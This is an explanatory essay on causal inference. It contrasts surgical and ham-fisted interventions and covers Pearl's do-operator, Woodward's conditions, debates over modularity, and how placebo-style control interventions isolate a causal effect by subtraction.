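# Ham-fisted and surgical interventions, and how a control intervention isolates a causal effect

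## What a surgical intervention is

A common way to find out whether one thing causes another is to change the first and watch the second. Suppose a researcher testing whether a compound relieves pain gives people in pain a pill containing it, and an hour later they report feeling better. But taking any pill, even one made of sugar, raises people's expectation of relief, and that expectation may ease the pain by itself. The researcher changed both the compound in their bodies and their expectation, so the relief could come from either.

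The putative cause, X, is the amount of the compound in the body, and the outcome, Y, is relief from pain. The expectation of relief, S, is a side effect of the intervention, meaning a change that can affect Y by a route that does not pass through X. This is not the medical sense of the term, so a rash that has no bearing on pain would not count. An intervention is surgical if it changes X and affects Y, if at all, only through X. Handing out pills is not surgical because it also produces S. Most real interventions are ham-fisted, meaning that they fail this test in some way, but comparing one with a second, well-chosen intervention can often correct the problem. The surgical ideal still has to come first because it defines what the researcher is asking when she asks whether the compound works.

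### Why watching is not enough

She might instead compare people who have the compound in their blood with people who don't, without intervening. But people who take painkillers differ from people who don't, most obviously because they were already in pain. If bad pain both leads people to take the pill and lingers whatever they take, the people with the compound in their blood may report less relief than the others even though the compound works.

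A variable that acts on both the putative cause and the outcome in this way is a confounder. The philosopher James Woodward, in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, uses the standard example of a barometer. Atmospheric pressure affects both the needle and the weather, so the reading is correlated with storms, but pushing the needle down does not cause a storm. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, give a less tidy example: students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades, presumably because able students finish sooner, so telling a struggling student to work less would be bad advice. They stress that a larger sample does not help, because more data of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the same misleading correlation. Expert knowledge can help by ruling out some of the rival causal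 explanations, and so can data of a different kind, such as the results of interventions.

Woodward's core idea is that X causes Y if some suitable manipulation of X would change Y, whereas a claim that they are correlated implies nothing about what would happen to Y if someone changed X. The meaning of a causal claim therefore depends on which manipulations count as suitable.

### Graphs, equations and the do-operator

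A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. In the pill example, let Z be how bad the pain was at the start and T be whether the person takes the pill. Arrows run from Z to T and Y, because bad pain leads people to take pills and also leaves them with less relief. Arrows run from T to X and S, because taking the pill delivers the compound and raises the expectation. Another arrow runs from S to Y. The question is whether there is also an arrow from X to Y.

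Structural equations add how each variable gets its value. Every variable is a function of its direct causes and an error term U, which stands for all the influences that the model leaves out:

T = f(Z, U₁)
X = g(T, U₂)
S = h(T, U₃)
Y = aX + bS + cZ + U₄

The last equation is linear only for simplicity. In these equations, the right-hand side determines the left and not the reverse, so they cannot be rearranged like ordinary equations. In Lange and Kording's example, rain wets the ground, but soaking the ground with a hose does not produce rainclouds. The compound relieves pain if the coefficient a is positive.

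The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave a precise rule for what it means to set a variable in such a system, and wrote the operation as do(X = x). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out how it works. For the pill, the steps are these:

1. Delete the equation that used to determine X, which is X = g(T, U₂).
2. Write X = x in its place.
3. Leave every other equation as it was, and put x wherever X occurs in them.
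4. Solve for Y.

The first step removes the arrow from T to X in the graph, so the amount of compound no longer depends on whether the person took a pill. The last equation becomes Y = ax + bS + cZ + U₄, where the expectation and the severity keep the values they would have had anyway. If we repeat this with another amount, x′, and subtract the second equation from the first, the other terms cancel, leaving a(x − x′), the contribution of the compound alone.

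Observing that X = x differs from setting X to x, because someone found with the compound in their blood has very probably taken a pill, and so probably expects relief and probably started out in worse pain. If the compound were inert (a = 0), the distribution of relief given do(X = x) would be the same for every x, but among people observed to have X = x it would still generally vary with x.

Forcing everybody to take the pill is do(T = 1). This deletes the equation for T, so severity no longer determines who takes the pill, but it leaves the equations for X and S unchanged, and both variables respond. The intervention is surgical with respect to T, and it shows whether taking the pill relieves pain. It falls short only if the researcher wants to attribute the relief to the compound. Whether an action is surgical therefore depends on which putative cause the researcher is testing.

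Two systems of equations can fit all the same observations and still disagree about interventions. Leave expectation and severity aside for a moment, and let Q be how well the person sleeps that night. One model has the compound act on relief, and both of them act on sleep:

Y = aX + U
Q = mX + nY + V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives Q = kX + W, where k = m + an and W = nU + V. The first equation and this new one form a rewritten pair with the same solutions as the original pair, so both imply the same correlations among X, Y and Q. But the two pairs conflict when read as causal claims. The original pair implies that relieving the pain by some other means, such as a cold pack, would improve sleep, while the rewritten pair implies that it would have no effect. One could reject the rewritten pair because its error terms overlap (U occurs in both), and modellers commonly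 assume that error terms are independent. Lange and Kording call that assumption "a modeling approximation or a convenient fiction", since it means assuming there are no unobserved confounders. An intervention on Y would show directly whether Y affects Q.

Definitions of "the causal effect" differ. Pearl defines it as the whole distribution of Y under do(X = x), which mixes the contribution of X with that of everything else that bears on Y. An alternative, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates with Woodward, is the value of Y when an intervention sets X to x, minus its value when an intervention sets X to x′ in the same background circumstances. The second definition suits the pill better, because the researcher wants to know what the compound adds. The condition about background circumstances matters when the equation for Y is not linear. For example, if the compound works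 better in hopeful patients, its effect depends on the patient's level of expectation.

### Woodward's four conditions

Pearl's operator sets X by stipulation, without specifying what process in the world could do this. Woodward represents that process as a separate variable, I, and lists the conditions it must meet to count as an intervention on X with respect to Y. In the example, I is whatever the researcher does to change the amount of compound in the patient.

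The first condition is that I takes complete control of X, so that the earlier causes of X no longer influence it. Suppose the patients keep a supply of the compound at home. Those in the worst pain will top up their dose, so the amount in the body will again depend on severity. High doses will then go with stubborn pain, which will make the compound look weaker than it is.

Next, I must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. The pill itself breaks this condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which a drug has no effect on recovery but is given in a way that produces a placebo effect. Patients who take it recover more often, so a researcher who looks only at who took the drug and who recovered will conclude that it works. Tossing a coin to decide who gets a pill and who gets nothing does not fix this, since the people who get a pill will still expect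 relief.

A coin does help with the third condition, that no cause of I may also affect Y by another route. Suppose a doctor chooses who gets the compound and prefers patients with mild pain, who would have felt better by evening anyway. The compound will then seem more effective than it is, even if the doctor chose freely. The philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price tried to explain causation through the free acts of agents, but free action is not enough. An experimenter who checks the atmospheric pressure and then freely sets the barometer needle to match it will find that the needle's position is still correlated with storms.

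Finally, the other causes of Y must keep the values they had. This overlaps with the second condition, but it also covers coincidence. Suppose a nurse happens to bring hot-water bottles on the day the patients receive the compound. The intervention did not cause the warmth, and the two had no common cause, but a second cause of relief still changed along with X. The condition exempts anything on the path from I through X to Y. If the compound works by reducing inflammation, inflammation must be free to change. It is a mediator, a variable through which the cause produces its effect, and holding it fixed would remove the effect the researcher was looking for.

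An intervention on X alone allows mediators to change, so it measures the total effect of X on Y, summed over all routes. That total can be zero even when X affects Y along individual routes. Woodward discusses a well-known example in which birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly but lower it indirectly by preventing pregnancy, which is also a risk factor. If the two effects cancelled exactly, no intervention on the pills alone would change the rate of thrombosis. To measure the direct effect, one would need a separate intervention to hold pregnancy fixed while varying the pills.

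Every condition after the first mentions Y, so the same act can meet the conditions for one outcome and fail them for another. Giving someone the pill is ham-fisted if the outcome is pain, because expecting relief can itself affect pain. The same act may be surgical if the outcome is the amount of the compound's breakdown products in the urine, which the expectation presumably doesn't influence.

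The conditions also use causal terms, which looks circular in a theory of causation. Woodward accepts that they cannot reduce causal facts to non-causal ones. But none of the four requires the researcher to know already whether X causes Y. She can be confident that a coin toss has no connection with the severity of anyone's pain without knowing whether the compound works. If she couldn't, it would be hard to see how anyone could learn from experiments. Pearl's version is more open to the charge of circularity, because it requires every mechanism except the one that sets X to stay intact, including any mechanism that leads from X to Y.

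### Modularity

The third step of the do-operator, "leave every other equation as it was", assumes that the world is modular, meaning that one can change one causal relation in the system without changing the others. Lange and Kording illustrate this with the hose again. Turning on the hose wets the ground but does not change how rain wets it.

In terms of probabilities, and with independent error terms, the pill model splits into one factor per variable:

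p(z, t, x, s, y) = p(z) · p(t | z) · p(x | t) · p(s | t) · p(y | x, s, z)

Under do(X = x), a factor that puts all the probability on the chosen amount replaces p(x | t), and the other four factors stay the same. If the physical means of changing X also changed one of those four, the calculation would no longer describe the actual system. This is why Lange and Kording write that without modularity "there is no do-calculus", Pearl's set of rules for working out the effects of interventions from observational data.

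An interaction between the compound and expectation is compatible with modularity. If the compound strengthens the effect of expectation on pain, the equation for Y contains a term in which X multiplies S, and that equation holds before and after the intervention. Modularity is breached if the researcher injects the compound in a sedative solution and expectation has less influence on pain in drowsy patients. The coefficient b then changes because of how she delivered the compound, not because of the compound itself, and an equation that she estimated on wakeful patients will give the wrong answer for drowsy ones.

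Whether most causal systems are modular is disputed. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has long argued that many are not, and Lange and Kording take the criticism seriously, noting that people usefully divide many real systems into separate mechanisms even though there may be no physically possible intervention that targets just one of them. One can still write do(X = x) on paper for such a system, but it is much less clear what the result refers to.

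### An ideal that real experiments need not reach

The moon's gravity causes the tides. A surgical test of this claim would change the moon's pull on the sea and leave alone everything else that affects the tides. The obvious way to shift the moon is with another massive body, but that body would also pull on the sea, which violates the second condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that there may be no physically possible process that meets both conditions. Woodward holds that the causal claim is still true, because Newtonian theory specifies what the tides would do if only the moon's pull were different.

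On this view, a surgical intervention is part of what a causal claim means, even if no one can perform it. "The compound relieves pain" means that the relief would be different if the amount of compound in the body were different and the person's expectation, initial pain and so on were the same. We can imagine the compound appearing in the bloodstream without the person noticing.

Cartwright objects that this mistakes one test for the meaning of the concept, and so withholds the word "cause" wherever the test cannot be run. The reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that the account requires only that there be a fact about what would happen under the intervention, and evidence for that fact can come from anywhere. As Woodward points out, someone who concludes from purely observational studies that smoking causes lung cancer is committed to a claim about what certain experiments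 would show. This seems a fair answer, but it doesn't remove the practical difficulty of learning about causes when the experiment cannot be run. The theory of the tides is good enough to stand in for the missing experiment, but there is no such theory for pain, so the researcher has to learn what she can from interventions she can carry out.

Some departures from the ideal do little harm to the study. Frederick Eberhardt and Richard Scheines have studied "soft" interventions, which add a new and independent source of variation to X without cutting it off from its old causes. Giving people random amounts of extra money is a soft intervention on their income, because the rest of their income still depends on whatever it depended on before. So the patients with a private supply at home need not ruin the study. If the researcher gives extra doses at random, the first condition fails, but the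 added part of X still has no connection with severity, and she can learn from how relief varies with it. The patients' expectation of relief is a harder problem. As long as each extra dose arrives as an extra pill, expectation rises with the amount of the compound, and randomising the doses cannot separate their effects.

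## How ham-fisted interventions mislead

A ham-fisted intervention can lead a researcher to find an effect where there is none (a false positive), miss a real one (a false negative), or get its size wrong, sometimes so badly that a harmful cause looks helpful. Which mistake is likely depends on how the intervention falls short of being surgical. The most familiar fault is changing something else along with the intended cause, as when a pill changes patients' expectations as well as delivering the compound. An intervention can also alter the way the cause acts, leave the cause partly under the control of whatever normally influences it, change a variable that is a mixture of different things, or trigger a reaction that cancels its effect.

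### Changing a second cause of the outcome

The literature calls an intervention with a side effect like the pill's fat-handed or ham-handed. If it changes X by ΔX and S by ΔS, the outcome changes by aΔX + bΔS. A researcher who credits the whole change to X will divide it by ΔX and report

a + b(ΔS/ΔX)

when the right answer is a. If the compound is inert, the second term produces a false positive. If the second term is equal and opposite to a, it produces a false negative. Otherwise the size is wrong. Expectation eases pain, so in this example the compound will look better than it is.

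*Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, by the philosopher Dong, discusses an argument from epidemiology. Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued that reducing obesity through exercise would lower mortality more than reducing it through diet, because the two have different side effects. Exercise presumably strengthens the heart even in people who lose no weight. Suppose that weight loss itself prevents three deaths per thousand people, that exercise prevents another five by other routes, and that diet prevents another one. An exercise trial would then show eight deaths prevented per thousand, and a diet trial four. A researcher who took either figure as the effect of obesity would overestimate it, because weight loss itself prevented only three of those deaths.

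Hernán and Taubman concluded that research meant to inform policy might do better to study diet and exercise than obesity. Dong replies that the disagreement between the trials does not show that obesity has an inconsistent effect. In the invented numbers, obesity has the same effect in both trials, and the side effects account for the whole difference. If other data show by how much exercise lowers mortality without changing weight, the researcher can subtract that amount. Or she can measure a variable on the side route, such as heart fitness, and adjust for it. Dong admits that the data for either correction may not exist.

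As with the pill, randomising does not remove the error. Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, derives the same error term for linear systems and remarks that zero is as much a value as any other. A researcher who treats her intervention as surgical therefore claims to know that its side effect is zero, just as she would claim to know its size if she subtracted five deaths per thousand to correct for it.

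Sometimes she does know that it is zero. If factory hooters sound in Manchester just as workers leave their factories in London, we can test whether one causes the other by sounding a Manchester hooter at an odd hour. We can be fairly sure that whatever we do to sound the hooter won't make anyone in London leave work, except possibly through the sound itself. We seldom have such good reason to rule out other effects when we give someone a pill.

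### Changing a causal relation

An intervention can also change how strongly one variable affects another. In a graph, we could draw this as an arrow from the intervention to the middle of another arrow. The sedative solution was an example: it delivered the compound but also made expectation count for less. Suppose it lowers the coefficient of expectation from b to b′. The patients' relief before and after is then

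Y₀ = aX₀ + bS₀ + cZ + U
Y₁ = aX₁ + b′S₁ + cZ + U

and the difference is

Y₁ − Y₀ = a(X₁ − X₀) + b(S₁ − S₀) + (b′ − b)S₁.

The first term is the effect of the compound. The second is an ordinary side effect, which the researcher can remove if she measures expectation and knows b. The third remains even if expectation has not changed. She could give every patient a questionnaire, find that S₁ equals S₀, and wrongly conclude that expectation had nothing to do with her result. Here b′ is smaller than b, so the compound looks weaker than it is and she may miss its effect. If b′ were larger than b, the compound would look stronger than it is, and she could not tell from measurements of S which had happened. To find b′ she would have to run a new experiment that varies expectation among sedated patients, and she has no reason to do so unless she already suspects the sedative.

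This is a more serious failure than fat-handedness because it undermines the model she would use to make the correction. Boone's *Robustness and Modularity* quotes Woodward's definition, on which a system is modular if there is some way to intervene on each dependent variable that disrupts only that variable's equation. A system can therefore be modular even though one particular intervention disrupts several equations. If she can deliver the compound without a sedative, the problem is her method, and she can change it. But if every possible way of delivering the compound changed the role of expectation, no change of method would help, because the system itself would not be modular.

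Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum, are a real example. A strong input makes them fire a burst of electrical spikes, sustained mainly by sodium flowing into the cell. In 2005 experiments that Boone describes, Swensen and Bean studied mice without the gene for one type of sodium channel. The mice's Purkinje cells still fired in bursts. They had more calcium channels than normal, and their potassium current, which opposes firing and usually grows as calcium enters the cell, responded less to calcium.

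Someone who saw only the bursts might have concluded that this sodium channel plays no part in them, which would have been a false negative. Measuring the calcium would not have corrected this error, because the equation for normal cells, which no longer held, would have led her to expect the extra calcium to bring a large opposing current.

### Leaving the old causes at work

An exercise programme is a soft intervention on body weight, because appetite and ordinary habits still influence what people weigh. (It is also fat-handed, so one intervention can have both faults.) For the patients with a private supply of the compound, a little algebra shows where the danger of softness lies. Leave expectation aside, let I be the amount of compound that the researcher adds at random, and let the patients take more on their own account the worse their pain is:

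X = rZ + I
Y = aX + cZ + U

If she compares relief with the total amount of compound in the body, the slope she finds is

a + cr · Var(Z)/Var(X),

where Var stands for the variance, a measure of spread. Bad pain lingers, so c is negative, and r is positive, so the compound looks weaker than it is. If she compares relief with the amount that she added, the slope is simply a, because I has no connection with severity and raises X one for one. Economists use the same reasoning when they look for an "instrument", a source of variation in X that is unrelated to the other causes of Y.

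Soft interventions do give less precise estimates. Severity still affects the total dose, and a small random addition may change relief too little to distinguish from other variation, so the typical error of a well-analysed soft intervention is a false negative. A larger study would correct this error, but not fat-handedness. Eberhardt and Scheines note in *Interventions and Causal Inference* that randomly assigning the values of a variable is sometimes impossible or unethical, and isn't always the best choice even when researchers can do it.

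Even surgical interventions miss some causal relations. Suppose exactly half of all patients have a hidden trait. Patients with the trait feel relief only if the compound is in their bodies, and patients without the trait feel relief only if it isn't. Giving everybody the compound would change how every patient feels, but the share who feel relief would still be one half. An experimenter who cannot observe the trait would see no difference between the treated and untreated groups.

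Eberhardt has built a more elaborate case on the same principle, with three observed variables (X, an intermediate variable M, and Y) and two hidden causes. In one model X affects Y both directly and through M, and in the other only through M. The models predict the same results whether a researcher only observes the variables, sets any one of them, or sets any two. So no surgical intervention on the observed variables can reveal the direct effect, but an experiment that also controlled the hidden causes would.

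A soft intervention on X does not distinguish the two models either, but one on M does. In Eberhardt's numerical example, the intervention only has to raise the probability of M from 0.8 to 0.85 when X and one of the hidden causes are both present. This changes how much we can infer about the hidden cause from M, so the two models make different predictions. The case depends on an exact balance of probabilities that almost any small change would destroy. It is more of a problem for anyone who wants to define direct causation by the results of surgical interventions than for a researcher planning an experiment.

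### Changing a mixture

Total cholesterol has two main components: low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which promotes heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which protects against it. The graph has an arrow from each component to heart disease. The links from the components to the total differ because LDL and HDL make up total cholesterol rather than cause it.

Dong imagines a trial in which diet keeps total cholesterol high in one group and medium in another, and the second group turns out to be 20 per cent less likely to develop heart disease. A medium total can consist of medium amounts of both LDL and HDL or of a lot of LDL and little HDL, and these mixtures carry different risks. The trial therefore does not establish that lowering total cholesterol by that much reduces the risk by a fifth. Following Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines, Dong calls such an intervention ambiguous.

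To see how far the answers can diverge, let the risk be pL − qH, where L and H are the amounts of LDL and HDL, and p and q are positive. If a share f of a one-unit reduction in the total comes from LDL and the rest from HDL, the risk falls by

fp − (1 − f)q.

A diet that lowers only LDL reduces the risk by p, and one that lowers only HDL raises it by q. A diet for which f = q/(p + q) has no effect. Two careful trials of different diets could therefore produce conflicting results that are both correct. The error comes when someone applies a result to a different diet and gets the size, or even the direction, of the effect wrong.

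The researcher can't treat HDL as just another side effect to hold fixed, because changing the total would then change only LDL, and she would no longer be testing total cholesterol. Even an intervention that met all of Woodward's conditions would not give a definite answer, because total cholesterol has no single effect on heart disease. The remedy is to choose different variables, in this case LDL and HDL themselves.

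Dong doesn't recommend always using the finest variables available, because coarse ones are easier to measure and cover more cases. Biodiversity is a poor guide to the stability of ecosystems in general, since species can interact differently in two equally diverse habitats, but it may work well as a causal variable among ecosystems with similar interactions. The choice also depends on the outcome being studied. Total cholesterol might have an unambiguous effect on some other aspect of health.

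### When the system compensates

Putting a candle beside a room's thermostat to warm the room will cool most of it. The thermostat registers the candle's heat and turns the furnace down, so the temperature stays the same at the thermostat and falls everywhere else. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2013) uses this example to show how control systems mislead people who investigate causes. They could wrongly conclude that candles give off no heat if they measure the temperature beside the thermostat, or that candles cool the air if they measure it across the room.

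The graph contains a loop. A disturbance D (the candle) and the controller's output O (the furnace) both affect the controlled variable P (the temperature at the thermostat), and P in turn affects O. In Kennaway's simplest model,

P = O + D
rate of change of O = k(R − P),

where R is the setting of the thermostat and k determines how fast the controller responds. If D rises by one unit, P rises above R and the output falls. It goes on falling until P equals R again, by which time O has fallen by one unit. The better the controller works, the less trace the disturbance leaves on P.

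Kennaway simulated this model for 1,000 seconds with a randomly varying disturbance. The correlation between the disturbance and the output was −0.999, although neither acts directly on the other. Both have direct causal links with the controlled variable, yet their correlations with it were 0.043 for the disturbance and 0.002 for the output, too small to distinguish from chance. The two effects of birth control pills on thrombosis would cancel only by coincidence, but a control system produces the cancellation as part of its normal operation, and the cancellation persists if we alter k somewhat or collect more data.

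The experimenter who finds no effect is right that the candle has almost no total effect on the temperature at the thermostat, and a surgical intervention would show the same. Her result is a false negative only for the direct effect, which the furnace has masked. She might try to set the controlled variable itself, but Kennaway points out that she would have to overpower the controller. That would put the system into a state where it may not work normally. If she pushed less hard, she would only add another disturbance for the controller to cancel.

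The masking can help reveal a control system. If a disturbance has a clear physical path to a variable but the variable hardly moves, a controller may be holding it steady, and anything that changes to oppose the disturbance may be the controller's output. Applying disturbances to look for this pattern is called the test for the controlled variable, and it works only with disturbances that the controller can counteract.

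In their other experiment on Purkinje cells, Swensen and Bean used a drug to block the sodium current too briefly for the cells to make new channels. The cells kept firing in bursts. Blocking the sodium current changed the shape of the spikes, which reduced the opposing potassium currents by about half, so the small net current that drives the bursts remained. According to Boone, this compensation holds until the sodium current has fallen by about 50 per cent. Beyond that point the bursts do depend on the sodium current, so a researcher who tried only small doses would get a false negative that larger doses could correct.

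### Is the world modular?

Cartwright argues that modularity generally fails, contrary to the most ambitious claim for it, that it holds wherever there is causation. The version she attacks requires every effect in a system to have its own cause, which can vary that effect over its whole range without affecting anything else. In her example, a toaster's lever moves when the toast is done, which pushes up the rack and breaks the electric circuit. The lever plainly causes the rack to move, but the rack is bolted to the lever and must move exactly as it does, so no part of the working toaster moves only the rack.

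Cartwright thinks that counting the bolts as a further cause of the rack's movement confuses the causes at work in the toaster with the facts that make it a toaster of that design. The law relating levers to racks is not general and holds only in machines put together in this way. She also imagines a device that works only in a vacuum, sealed so that nobody can reach one part without affecting all the others. If causation required modularity, either nobody could build such a device or the steps inside it would not be causes and effects, and both are hard to believe.

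The philosopher Daniel Hausman points out that the cause we name is never the complete cause. The lever both moves the rack and breaks the circuit, but each effect also depends on conditions that the other does not, including the absence of interference. Cartwright replies that interference often destroys a causal relation instead of adding to its result. Something that jams the rack stops the lever from moving it at all, and so cannot serve as the independent cause that modularity requires.

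Hausman and Woodward went further and treated the link between causation and manipulation as part of the concept of a cause. This view is attractive partly because it directly explains why experiments are evidence for causal claims. They also used modularity to argue for the causal Markov condition, which holds that once we know a variable's direct causes, other variables carry no further information about it unless they are among its effects. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) acknowledge that Cartwright had exposed gaps in their argument and reconstruct it, but they are not persuaded by some of her other criticisms.

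The toaster does seem to refute the claim that every effect in a working machine has a separate cause we could use to control it. It may not refute the weaker claim that we could replace the law for one effect while leaving the others as they were. We could unbolt the rack and move it by hand, and the lever would still break the circuit, which is closer to what Pearl's operator describes. Cartwright mentions this weaker kind of modularity and sees no reason why it must always hold, but it is not the target of her argument.

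A different challenge comes from biology. According to the philosopher Sandra Mitchell, disabling a gene in an animal has little or no visible effect in up to 30 per cent of experiments. She suggests that in some of these cases other genes have taken on new roles. If disabling one gene changes how the others act, the causal relations are not independent, so the system is not modular.

Boone first questions the evidence. Other estimates put such results at 10 to 15 per cent, and some of them occur only because nobody has looked in the right place. The German Mouse Clinic used standard procedures to examine more than 80 lines of mice with disabled genes and found previously unknown abnormalities in 95 per cent of them. In another case, researchers ran many tests on mice that lacked a certain hormone receptor and found nothing wrong. They then made the mice swim for an unrelated experiment and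 noticed that the mice took unusually long to dry. Their coats held nearly twice as much water as normal because some of their glands did not work properly.

Boone's main argument is that feedback is compatible with modularity. A spider that loses a leg walks badly at first, and its remaining legs take on new roles only gradually, as a later effect of the loss. Modularity fails when an intervention changes relations to which the altered variable has no causal connection. In a mousetrap, for example, it would fail if pulling the hammer back to a new position changed how the spring's strength affects the force of the blow, with no mechanism to account for the change. The drug experiment on Purkinje cells does not violate modularity. Less sodium changes the spike and so reduces the potassium current, but the current's effect on firing stays the same.

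This answers Mitchell well where researchers have traced the chain of causes. For the mice without the sodium channel gene, it is still partly a hypothesis that altered firing drove the changes in calcium and potassium. This answer also risks making modularity too easy to defend, since one could describe almost any altered relation as a later effect whose mechanism nobody has found yet. Boone accepts that a set of relations may be modular on one timescale and not on another. A researcher who measures a system only after it has adjusted may see an apparent failure of modularity, and she faces much the same difficulty whether or not the failure is real.

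### Choosing between imperfect tools

In *To Better Twist the Lion's Tail*, the philosopher of neuroscience Craver holds that no real intervention is ideal, and that the notion of an ideal intervention emphasises only precision, one of ten virtues a tool for intervening can have. Others include the range over which it can change a variable, whether the change is reversible, how reliably it works, and whether it produces conditions like those in a living animal. Craver draws the list from the development of optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so researchers can switch them on or off. Its developers improved it partly by designing light-sensitive proteins that respond at higher frequencies than natural ones without producing spurious electrical signals. They cared a great deal about imitating natural activity, which is a different aim from making the intervention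 more surgical.

A more selective intervention can disturb the rest of the system more. In the Purkinje cell experiments, disabling a gene removed one type of sodium channel, whereas the drug blocked the sodium current more broadly. But the genetic change was permanent, which gave the cells time to alter their other channels, while the drug acted too briefly for that. A researcher who wanted to know what the sodium current does in an otherwise normal cell would have had good reason to prefer the drug.

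The way medical researchers handle the placebo effect also suggests that they can do without surgical interventions. They let the drug raise patients' expectations and give the comparison group something meant to raise them equally. As Cartwright observes, they don't look for a way to give the drug without affecting expectations.

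## How a control intervention isolates an effect

A surgical intervention must change the cause without the side effects. It is often easier to produce the side effects without the cause, which is what a control intervention does. For example, it is hard to give people a painkiller openly without raising their hopes of relief, but it is easy to make a pill with no painkiller in it. Giving the active pill is the test intervention, and giving the inert pill is the control intervention. If both raise expectations by the same amount, any extra relief from the active pill must come from the painkiller itself.

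Goodman-Wilson (2011), in *The Manipulated Mechanism*, calls this the method of subtraction and states three conditions that a control must meet. The account is part of his defence of modularity. Critics such as Cartwright had pointed to systems in which nobody can change one part alone. He replies that researchers can often combine interventions and then reason as if they had made a surgical one. He calls this "as-if modular independence". In the pill example, suppose the compound does nothing. Relief would still depend on whether a patient receives a pill, because patients expect pills to work. But the difference in relief between the two pills would be zero, as it would be after a surgical intervention.

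### The method step by step

Suppose that one pill raises both the amount of compound in the body and the patient's expectation by one unit, and that relief is

Y = 2X + 3S + u,

where u stands for everything else that affects relief. Let u be 0, so that an untreated patient gets no relief at all. The researcher then proceeds as follows:

1. Give the test intervention and measure the outcome. With the active pill, X = 1 and S = 1, so relief is 5.
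2. Ask what else the test intervention changes that could affect the outcome. Here the answer is expectation.
3. Find a control intervention that makes those other changes and leaves X alone. With an inert pill that looks and tastes the same, X = 0 and S = 1.
4. Apply the control to the same patient on another day, or to a similar patient, and measure the outcome in the same way. Relief is now 3.
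5. Subtract the control result from the test result. The compound contributes 5 − 3 = 2, which is its true coefficient.

If she had compared the active pill with no treatment and credited the whole difference to the compound, she would have reported 5.

She could also have corrected that figure by measuring expectation and adjusting for it, but then she would have needed to know how much the pill raises expectation and how much expectation eases pain. The subtraction requires only that the two pills raise expectation equally.

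It can even remove side effects she never thought of. Taking a pill usually involves a glass of water and a few minutes of somebody's attention, and either might ease pain a little. If she gives the inert pill in the same way, patients in both conditions get the water and the attention, so their effects cancel out when she compares the conditions. It therefore makes sense to build a control by copying the whole test procedure and removing only the part that changes the cause. She still has to think about step 2, since the missing ingredient may have given the pill a taste or some other property that affects the patient by another route.

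Researchers can subtract images as well as single numbers. Goodman-Wilson mentions brain-imaging studies in which they lay a control image over an experimental one and filter out whatever the two have in common.

### The three conditions

Goodman-Wilson states the conditions for any set of variables V. Let X be the variable in V that the researcher wants to change, and let H contain the other variables in V that her ham-fisted intervention also changes. (H leaves out anything that changes only because X does.) His conditions are these:

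- Subject Similarity: the test subject and the control subject have the same causal and functional structure with respect to V.
- Control Similarity: the control intervention changes all the variables in H and no others, in exactly the same way as the test intervention.
- Control Difference: the control intervention does not change X at all.

For short, these are the subject condition, the similarity condition and the control-difference condition. "Causal structure" means which variables affect which, and "functional structure" means the equations that describe how.

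We can see why each condition matters by writing out the outcomes of the two interventions, with T for test and C for control:

Y_T = a_T X_T + b_T S_T + u_T
Y_C = a_C X_C + b_C S_C + u_C

As they stand, the difference between them tells us little, because it could come from any of the six terms. The subject condition lets us drop the subscripts on a, b and u. The u's then cancel, and the contrast between test and control is

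Y_T − Y_C = a(X_T − X_C) + b(S_T − S_C).

The similarity condition makes S_T equal to S_C, so the second term is zero for any b and the contrast reduces to a(X_T − X_C). The control-difference condition ensures that X_T and X_C differ. If the control changed X as much as the test did, the contrast would be zero however well the compound worked.

Two of the conditions are stricter than the algebra requires. With several side effects, the contrast contains one term for each, and these terms could add up to zero even if none of them was zero. But a researcher could hardly rely on that without knowing all the coefficients, so it is safer to match each side effect separately. The control could also contain a small, known dose of the compound, because the researcher could divide the contrast by the difference in dose. If the control leaves X alone, the contrast gives the whole effect of the dose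 without that calculation.

Goodman-Wilson's wording of the subject condition seems too weak for this derivation. It guarantees that a and b are the same for both subjects, but it does not clearly guarantee that u is. Two patients might respond the same way to the compound and to expectation while one recovers faster for an unrelated reason. If the patient who takes the inert pill has u = 1, her relief will be 4 instead of 3, and the compound will appear to contribute 1 instead of 2. The subjects must therefore be alike in everything that affects the outcome, including the values of causes that neither intervention changes.

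People change between tests, so testing the same person twice doesn't make the subjects exactly alike. Nobody can observe one person both taking and not taking the active pill at the same moment. Researchers call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Causal Inference*, a guide to research design, covers it.

The usual solution is to compare groups. Random assignment cannot remove the effect of expectation, but it helps with the subject condition. As the political scientist Jason Seawright explains, if researchers assign enough people at random, the average outcome in the treated group will be very close to the average that the control group would have had under the same treatment, and vice versa. The groups then have nearly the same average u. If the compound works better for some patients than for others, the difference between the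 groups gives its average effect, which may differ from the effect on any particular person.

Goodman-Wilson treats subtraction as a special case of a broader strategy in which researchers learn about one system by experimenting on another with the same causal and functional structure. The subjects do not have to be people, or even made of the same material. In 1921 the pharmacologist Otto Loewi tested whether the vagus nerve slows the heart by releasing a chemical. He stimulated the nerve of one frog heart, collected the fluid and transferred it to a second heart whose vagus nerve he had removed. The second heart also slowed down. Loewi's conclusion about the first heart depended on the two hearts responding to the chemical in the same way. Using the same species and preparation was a convenient way to ensure this, but Goodman-Wilson sees no reason the species had to be the same.

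Transferring fluid is also a ham-fisted way to deliver a chemical, because the disturbance itself might slow the receiving heart. Fluid from a heart with an unstimulated nerve would make a natural control, since it would cause the same disturbance without delivering the chemical.

### Two subtractions in a test of painkillers

Goodman-Wilson's main illustration is a test in which people keep a hand in ice water for as long as they can bear it. The time measures how well they tolerate pain, but besides any drug they have taken, it depends on how long the hand takes to cool, how long the signal takes to reach the brain, and how well each person tolerates pain to begin with.

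Suppose a woman can tolerate cold on her hand for 70 seconds after taking a painkiller, and for 40 seconds on another day without a pill. Subtracting 40 from 70 removes the time her hand took to cool, the delay in the nerves and her ordinary tolerance, which were present on both days. But the remaining 30 seconds still include the effect of expecting relief, because she had a pill to raise that expectation only on the first day. If she lasts 60 seconds after a sugar pill, the drug itself accounts for only 10 of those 30 seconds.

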